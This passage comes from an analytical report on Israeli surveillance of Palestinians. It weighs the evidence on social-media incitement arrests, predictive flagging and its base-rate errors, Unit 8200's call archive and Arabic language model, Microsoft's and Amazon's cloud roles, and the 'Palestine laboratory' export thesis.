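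Translation adds to the problem, because the courts work from Hebrew versions of Arabic posts. Yonatan Mendel, a scholar of Arabic, told Haaretz that Palestinians use *shahid* mainly to mean a victim, and would apply it even to someone who died of a heart attack at a checkpoint. Su'ad Zariqat, a widow from near Hebron, said her interrogator was troubled by a related word in a post about her husband, who had died in an accident in Israel. She spent eight months in administrative detention. The post may not have been the reason, because she had served a prison term in 2008 for contacts with hostile organisations and the evidence against her is secret. Because of that secrecy, she also could not show that the interrogator had misread the post.

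The army says it issues detention orders only on the basis of established security information, and that judges review them. Erdan also said that judges had to approve all arrests. In Sohaib's case, the judge saw the file five days after the arrest and had thirty more to review that afternoon.

Israel's civilian courts also heard more incitement cases during the wave, about 60 between October 2015 and the end of 2016, compared with 30 from 2011 to 2014. Military courts heard 160 to 170 cases concerning social media in the same fifteen months. The New Arab's *Israel's 'predictive policing' sees online crackdown on Palestinians* reported that Dareen Tatour, a Palestinian citizen of Israel, faced charges under the narrower civilian law over a poem titled "Resist, my people, resist". By then she had spent time in jail and well over a year under house arrest.

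openDemocracy's article, by the director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, says that Israel does not punish Jewish residents for their posts at all. That is an exaggeration. Police figures in the Haaretz investigation show that prosecutors did indict Jewish suspects, though they indicted nearly three times as many Arabs. An Israeli foundation had counted 175,000 calls for violence in Hebrew in a single year, half of them against Arabs. And the briefing officer acknowledged that the army did not use the prediction system to look for Jewish attackers.

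### Counting arrests and prevented attacks

Israel arrested 400 Palestinians identified through a system that used more than their social media posts, and the Palestinian Authority arrested another 400. The New Arab's *Precrime* (2017) correctly attributed the total to both forces. Advocates, including Al-Shabaka and openDemocracy, often say that Israel alone arrested about 800 Palestinians over their posts between 2015 and 2017, a figure that seems to come from adding the two counts. Haaretz separately counted "more than 200" Palestinians whom Israel had arrested for incitement on social media since October 2015.

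Fisher's *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks* reports that 7amleh counted about 300 arrests in the West Bank and East Jerusalem in 2017 on charges related to Facebook posts. Israel had published no official number. Another Palestinian group counted 145 arrests in 2018, 220 in 2020 and 410 in 2022, according to Palestina Komitee's *Israel arrested 410 Palestinians for social media activity in 2022, report says*. Arrests appear to halve between 2017 and 2018, but this may only be because the two groups counted differently.

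The Israeli claims about prevention are even harder to compare. In June 2018 Erdan said that monitoring had foiled over 200 attacks, meaning that over 200 people had confessed to planning one. Hanan Ashrawi, a senior Palestinian official, replied that interrogators can pressure anyone into confessing. *Shin Bet head* (Bob, 2018) reports that in November 2018 the Shin Bet's director, Nadav Argaman, told a parliamentary committee the agency had prevented 590 "potential" lone-wolf attacks in a year. In a speech covered by Fox News, Argaman had claimed more than 2,000 "potential lone wolf terrorists" for an earlier year. The Algemeiner's *Israel's Deceptive Quiet* (2018) gives 2,200 prevented attacks for 2016, 1,400 for 2017 and 400 for the first part of 2018.

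The figure of 2,200 prevented attacks matches the number of people the system had flagged by April 2017. If they are the same count, every flag was counted as a prevented attack, so by definition no flag could be a mistake. Taken literally, the claim would also mean that Palestinians had been about to carry out more than seven times as many attacks as they did.

### Why fewer attacks do not prove that the algorithm worked

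Erdan's ministry counted 170 serious attacks in 2016, 90 in 2017 and 25 in roughly the first half of 2018. Yisrael Katz, then intelligence minister, told Haaretz that the decline showed the right people had been arrested: "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks".

Attacks began to decline before the Shin Bet switched on its tool in January 2016, which complicates this argument. By Chorev's count, attacks and attempts jumped from an average of 3.3 a month to 64 in October 2015, then declined to seven or eight a month from April 2016. Chorev compares the wave to an epidemic that breaks out, peaks and fades to a low level as the idea loses its novelty. If he is right, attacks would have fallen considerably without any algorithm. Israel was also taking other measures at the time, such as making ordinary arrests, getting posts taken down and working with the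 Palestinian Authority.

The tool may still have helped, particularly with the later decline. Ramati found no evidence that it identified attackers or reduced violence, but a secret system could have successes that an outsider cannot see. Israel could settle much of the question from its own files, which show how many attackers the system had flagged beforehand and what became of the 1,400 or so people who were flagged but not arrested. If almost none of those people attacked anyone, most of the flags were probably wrong, unless officers intervened in some other way.

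Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system watches 50,000 young people, of whom 50 will attempt an attack this year. It flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The list contains 45 attackers and 999 people who would never have attacked anyone, so 96% of those flagged are innocent. If analysts could remove four in five of the innocent people without losing any attackers, about 200 innocent people would remain on the list with the 45 attackers.

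Guy Caspi, the head of a company that made predictive software for security agencies, told Haaretz that the attitude of intelligence organisations was "I don't care about 2 or 3 percent of false positives." Whether they should care depends on what happens to the people on the list. A visit to a teenager's parents may be worth making if one visit in twenty prevents a stabbing, but months in prison are much harder to defend at those odds. Katz accepted that some of those arrested might not have decided to attack. He called them "borderline cases" and thought the cause justified arresting them. Erdan's office said that the authorities quickly release people they have wrongly suspected, but it did not say how many there were.

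In February 2016 a Shin Bet official submitted an expert report saying that 70% of attackers with social media accounts had posted "extreme and irregular" expressions. Many later convictions drew on the report, but the military courts seem to have misinterpreted the figure. It measures how many attackers write such posts, while a judge needs to know how many people who write such posts become attackers. Ten months before he took part in a deadly attack on a Jerusalem bus, Bahaʾ ʿAlyan published "ten commandments for every martyr", which drew 39,000 likes, and some later attackers shared it. Even if people who liked that post had carried out all of the roughly 340 attacks, about 99% of those who liked it would have attacked nobody.

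Chorev's research supports the Israeli case on one point, which is that there were often signs to find, because many attackers had talked for months with online communities that encouraged them. The Jerusalem Post reported Argaman's view that big data let the Shin Bet home in on lone attackers in a way that had been impossible before. That is believable, but even a real signal can be far too common to justify an arrest.

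### From public posts to private messages

Unit 8200 also uses a system called "noisy message" to scan all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rate the risk of each one by looking for suspicious words, intelligence sources said in The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*. It can identify messages about weapons or wanting to die. Unit 8200 developed the system in the years after the 2015 attacks and was still using it in August 2025, when the unit also had an archive of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reports do not connect the system's ratings with the security ratings in Wolf Pack.

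Looking for signs that someone wants to die is reasonable, since many attackers had personal troubles. Chorev notes that registered suicides among Palestinians fell sharply during the wave of attacks and wonders whether the wave was partly a suicide epidemic. But most people who text a friend that they want to die are a danger only to themselves, and a security service is badly placed to give them the help they need.

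Newer software can do more than match words. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. One source said its training data came to 100 billion words of Arabic, some from intercepted conversations. Commercial models at the time handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which are scarce online, so even a call to say "I'm outside the school" was valuable training material.

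The evidence for this project is unusually good. Three security sources confirmed it, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had described it in a public lecture in 2024. He said the team's first reaction to ChatGPT was that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". The model was still in training in late 2024, and the sources did not know whether the army had begun using it.

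The army was already using smaller models that transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search for people who express anger at the occupation. One source said the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. The translations let commanders who know no Arabic go through the raw material and choose suspects. A source said that sometimes a division commander simply wanted "100 arrests per month" in his area.

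That remark points to a different danger from the one in the base-rate example. Even a perfectly accurate model would not protect someone whom a commander wanted to arrest anyway. Another intelligence officer, who had recently served in the West Bank, told +972 Magazine that when the army lacks a good enough reason to arrest someone, it finds an excuse in the stored data, and that hardly anyone there now counts as "clean". Several of the magazine's sources insisted that mass surveillance had saved Israeli lives, and both claims may be true. The army declined to answer specific questions about the language models and said that a "rigorous process led by professionals" governs its use of technology.

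### Arrests since October 2023

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel declared a state of emergency and changed its rules to make it easier to detain perceived security threats, according to the Danish Immigration Service. By April 2026 Israeli forces had detained about 23,000 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, most of whom they later released. Arab News' *Israel detains over 23,000 Palestinians since October 2023* (2026) takes this count from the Palestinian Prisoners' Society. The count covers detention on every ground and does not separate out arrests for incitement.

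*Arrests of Palestinian journalists since start of Israel-Gaza war* (2024), a running count by the Committee to Protect Journalists, documented 123 arrests in Israel, the West Bank, Gaza and Jerusalem by 23 November 2026, 117 of them by Israel and many without charge. Most of those arrested, and their lawyers, called the arrests retaliation for their journalism and commentary.

Arrests over posts continued in the autumn of 2026. On 23 October gunmen killed two soldiers near Hebron, and two nights later security forces arrested three Hebron residents, one aged 17, for praising the attack. Central Command had been monitoring their accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Three arrested in Hebron for online posts praising terrorists, supporting Hamas*. One had allegedly shared calls for Arab and Islamic armies to fight "occupying Zionists". In early November, troops arrested a schoolteacher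 in the village of Tell. The Jerusalem Post's *West Bank teacher arrested on suspicion of online incitement* reported that he had prayed online for four dead gunmen, whom he called his brothers and cousins, and had shared a drawing of a Hamas paraglider in the days after the 7 October 2023 attack.

The police presented these as cases of incitement and support for terrorism. They did not say that any of the four was planning an attack, or that an algorithm had found the posts, which soldiers could also have found using their phones.

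Later that month the Shin Bet and the police arrested eight people in the West Bank over a channel called Hilltop News, which they accused of passing off extremist incitement as news. The Jerusalem Post's *Eight detained in West Bank over incitement on 'Hadashot HaGvaot' group* connects the case with settler violence. So Israel does sometimes pursue incitement by settlers, but these arrests followed a months-long undercover investigation, whereas it arrested the three Hebron residents within two days of the attack they had praised.

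## The companies involved and the claim that the West Bank is a testing ground for exports

By 2019 the Israeli military had put face scanners at the crossings where Palestinians enter Israel from the West Bank. The software came from AnyVision, an Israeli start-up. In June of that year AnyVision announced a total of $74 million in investment from a group that included Microsoft's venture capital arm, PBS reported.

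### AnyVision and the audit

The use of AnyVision's software at the crossings was public knowledge, but a second, covert project was in dispute. TheMarker, an Israeli business paper, reported in July 2019 that cameras deep inside the West Bank also used the software to look for potential attackers. In October, NBC News cited five people familiar with the programme in reporting that the company's technology was being used to watch Palestinians throughout the West Bank. AnyVision denied this and told NBC that it "would not allow its technology to be used for that purpose", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft hires former US Attorney General to audit AnyVision's use*.

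Microsoft had published principles against using facial recognition for mass surveillance. It asked Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to find out whether AnyVision had broken those principles. The team planned to review documents and interview AnyVision's employees and others on the ground.

M12, Microsoft's venture arm, published the audit's result on 27 March 2020 in *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision*. According to the statement, the available evidence showed that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged "mass surveillance program in the West Bank" and never had. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that the auditors had confirmed the technology was in use at the crossings. The auditors evidently thought this use was compatible with Microsoft's principles, which makes some sense if the scanners made only one-to-one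 checks.

The audit is evidence against the broadest claim about AnyVision, but it does not rule out narrower ones. The law firm could get documents from AnyVision, which wanted to keep an important investor, but it could not compel the army to open its files, and AnyVision's own records of a covert military project might be incomplete. The journalists relied on anonymous sources and have not produced documents that would settle the matter.

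In the same statement, Microsoft announced that it would sell its stake, but it gave no date for completing the sale. The Washington Post later dated the divestment to May 2021, more than a year after the announcement. The sale may have closed then. Microsoft said it was selling because a minority investor has too little control over how a company uses sensitive technology, and it stopped making minority investments in any company that sells facial recognition. Microsoft did not ask AnyVision in the statement to leave the crossings.

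### A million calls an hour

Microsoft had far more control over its next controversial project, because the data sat on its own servers. Unit 8200 had previously stored the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, wanted to keep millions of people's calls, but the army's servers did not have the space. Late that year he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. According to an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, Nadella supported building a separate, customised area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage and computing platform.

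Storing everyone's calls lets an analyst listen to calls a person made before coming under suspicion. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour", but nobody has published the actual rate. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Unit 8200 would need about eight months to record that much at a million two-minute calls an hour. But dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, so some of the data belonged to others, and the leaked documents do not show how much was Unit 8200's.

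Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. They did not say how many arrests.

The reporters spoke to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and had internal Microsoft documents. The documents are good evidence that the meeting took place, that Microsoft stored the data, and that it expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. They are weaker evidence of what Microsoft knew, because the summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could work out that the data involved Palestinians, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

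Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls. It added that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. After publication, the military denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or had done so before, but Microsoft's own findings made that denial hard to believe within two months.

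### What Microsoft withdrew and what it kept

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli business once. In May 2025, it said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the Defence Ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August report, it ordered a new review and again hired Covington & Burling.

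On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* announced that the company had switched off specified subscriptions. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages and did not open the customer's files, so they could confirm that the military stored data and used AI but not what was in the recordings.

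After the decision, Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and, as Amnesty International (2025) pointed out, still supplied the Defence Ministry with other products. In October Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter in which it, Amnesty and other groups urged Microsoft to look beyond the subscriptions it had cancelled. Unit 8200 also seems to have kept its recordings. According to the Guardian's September report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

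Microsoft changed its general rules in June 2026, according to Adelson (2026) in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. It promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of whether customers comply with its terms, and new channels for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It also said it would re-examine how staff outside the United States handle security clearances. This matters because an employee sworn to secrecy by a foreign government may be unable to warn head office. With these rules, Microsoft could catch another Unit 8200 project earlier, but it still does not inspect what its customers store.

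The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection authority about the call archive, alleging that Microsoft's processing had "facilitated war crimes", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. On 7 December 2026, the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum filed a different complaint with the Dutch authority, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

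The Dutch case concerns Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Joop reported in *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* that permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on. Amnesty's Security Lab used technical records from a Microsoft whistleblower to confirm that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

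Other parts of the complaint are more speculative. The groups believe that one module is probably for facial recognition and say that the app's permissions could allow tracking around the clock, but they describe these as high-risk capabilities, not proven uses, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). A selfie check may also be only a one-to-one comparison, but it still extends checkpoint controls into permit holders' homes by requiring them to report their face and location after crossing.

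Microsoft said that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions, but that it does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons. EU privacy law can protect Palestinians who have never been to Europe, because it covers data processing by a company's European operations wherever the people concerned live. It is less clear how much Microsoft is responsible for, because the law puts the heavier duties on whoever decides why and how to collect the data, which here is the Israeli government. Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Dutch authority may have to pass the case to its Irish counterpart.

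### Amazon and the 3.5 million photographs

In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department responsible, Rolling Stone, told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. The department is named after a widely used army system that serves as a central database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026). Its records include millions of identity card photographs, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, so the army can have a picture of a person's face without stopping them in the street.

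It is not known how many of the 3.5 million photographs show people from the West Bank. Soldiers photographed Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza after the invasion of October 2023, but ynet notes that the report does not establish whether the uploaded pictures came from there. The Guardian did not publish the leaked documents with its article. It is unclear whether the project ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a summary of Haaretz's coverage. The documents also do not show what accuracy the army required, whether a person checked the matches, or whether a match led to a particular arrest. However, the army reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants.

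Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, objects that the newspaper never told readers what Rekognition can and cannot do. Truzman writes for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media. The objection has some merit, since Rekognition's customers set the match threshold and decide what to do about a match. But this makes the missing information about thresholds and human checks more important, and only the army can supply it.

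An Amazon spokesperson denied that soldiers had worked from the company's Tel Aviv offices and said that it did not discuss customers without their consent and had no "visibility" into what they run in its cloud, The Jerusalem Post reported. But if Rolling Stone told Amazon about the upload, Amazon knew something about the project without looking at the photographs. Microsoft's review had shown a year earlier that a cloud company can learn a lot from its own bills and emails. Amazon also sometimes restricts what customers do. Since 2020, it has stopped American police from using Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations.

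Amazon may have less freedom to act in Israel. Amazon and Google hold the contract for Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud programme. Davies and Abraham of The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the two companies had accepted "stringent & unorthodox controls" to win the contract. One control reportedly bars them from cutting off Israel's service even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

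### The "Palestine laboratory"

In *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), the Australian journalist Antony Loewenstein makes three claims that each need their own evidence: that Israel tests weapons and surveillance tools on Palestinians, that it advertises them as proven, and that it sells them to foreign governments that want them for that reason.

Israel's use of surveillance tools on Palestinians is a trial only if someone learns from the results and improves a product that is for sale. AnyVision is a reasonable example because its commercial product was used daily on thousands of faces at the crossings, although what the company learned is not public. Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack are poor examples because no foreign sale of either is known. Pegasus, the phone-hacking program that features heavily in Loewenstein's book, seems to have been sold abroad before it was used on Palestinians. Its Israeli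 maker, NSO Group, sold it to Mexico in 2011, while the hacks that researchers found on six Palestinian activists' phones dated from 2020 and 2021. Earlier secret use on Palestinians is possible, but the known order of events does not fit the testing-ground claim.

The claim about advertising is true of many arms makers, which routinely promote their products as "combat proven". NBC News also reported that AnyVision's West Bank project had won Israel's top defence prize in 2018, and that the defence minister credited the winner, without naming it, with preventing hundreds of attacks. But AnyVision publicly denied that the project existed, so it could hardly build a public brand on that work, though it might have told security agencies something different in private.

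Dany Tirza, who told Goodfriend that biometrics would let soldiers leave harmless people alone, uses his past more openly. In January 2022 AFP reported that his company, Yozmot, was developing a police body camera that could pick faces out of a crowd, using software from the Israeli firm Corsight AI. Tirza planned the West Bank barrier, and that experience is clearly relevant to police chiefs, but selling it is different from selling a camera already tested on Palestinians.

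Corsight's own software was tested in Gaza during the war. Soldiers told The New York Times that it struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces and wrongly linked some people to Hamas, according to The Verge Today. One of those people was the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom the army pulled out of the crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023.

Essex Police in England bought Corsight's software anyway and began using it on live cameras in 2024. To justify the choice, the force cited a score it said the software had achieved in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, not the software's use in Gaza. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that it could not find the figure in the institute's published results. Buyers may leave some reasons out of official documents, but this is direct evidence about one purchase, and the testing-ground claim needs more evidence of this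 kind.

According to The Markup, an American news site, AnyVision's customers included the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, the department store chain Macy's and a school district in Texas. A store that wants to spot shoplifters may value Israeli security experience in general, but it has little reason to care whether the technology was used in Hebron. The company changed its name to Oosto in 2021. Metropolis, an American parking company, later bought it, and its website now reads ["Oosto is now Metropolis"]. Calcalist, an Israeli business paper, reported a price of about $125 million, far less than investors had put in, so use at the crossings did not guarantee commercial success.

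Border surveillance offers better support for the testing-ground claim. In 2014 the US government chose the American subsidiary of Elbit, an Israeli arms maker, to build surveillance towers along the Mexican border in Arizona. Elbit had supplied detection equipment for Israel's West Bank barrier. After an earlier project had failed, the US government wanted equipment that already worked, so Elbit's record was an advantage.

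Export figures are less helpful than both sides tend to assume. Israel's Defence Ministry counted a record $14.8 billion in new defence export contracts for 2024, more than half of it with European countries. Missiles, rockets and air defence systems made up 48%. Many of these buyers did want weapons that had worked in war, but air defence systems are tested against incoming rockets, not through surveillance at checkpoints. The total also leaves out ordinary commercial sales, such as face recognition for a shop. It therefore shows that use in combat helps sell weapons, but it doesn't show whether use on Palestinians helps sell surveillance technology.

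Rhys Machold, a scholar of security at the University of Glasgow, raised a deeper objection in a 2018 article on earlier versions of the thesis. He argued that Israeli companies want customers to believe the occupation has given them unique expertise. Critics who call Palestine a laboratory condemn this expertise but accept that it exists, so they may end up repeating the industry's marketing. They also tend to overlook failed products and unpersuaded customers.

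Loewenstein's defenders can answer that false marketing can still work. If a police force buys a tool because it believes the army has proved it on Palestinians, the occupation has helped to sell the tool, even if the tool is bad. This answer supports part of the thesis, but only where buyers choose Israeli products for that reason. Elbit's towers are a good example of this, but Essex and Macy's are not.

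Israel also depends on foreign suppliers. The cameras that Amnesty found in East Jerusalem were Chinese and Dutch, and the call archive was stored on an American company's servers. Israeli exporters buy from abroad too. The Intercept (2025) reported that Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, two of Israel's largest arms makers, use Amazon's cloud services. If the West Bank is a testing ground, foreign companies are involved in the testing as well. Before the Gaza war, Microsoft's internal documents described the partnership with Unit 8200 as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, a marketing benefit similar to the one Loewenstein says Israeli firms gain.

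Israel's dependence on foreign technology companies also gives outsiders some power over it. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel, +972 Magazine reported. Three years later Microsoft cut off part of its service without a court order. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. If Israel builds them, foreign companies will find it harder to restrict its computing services.
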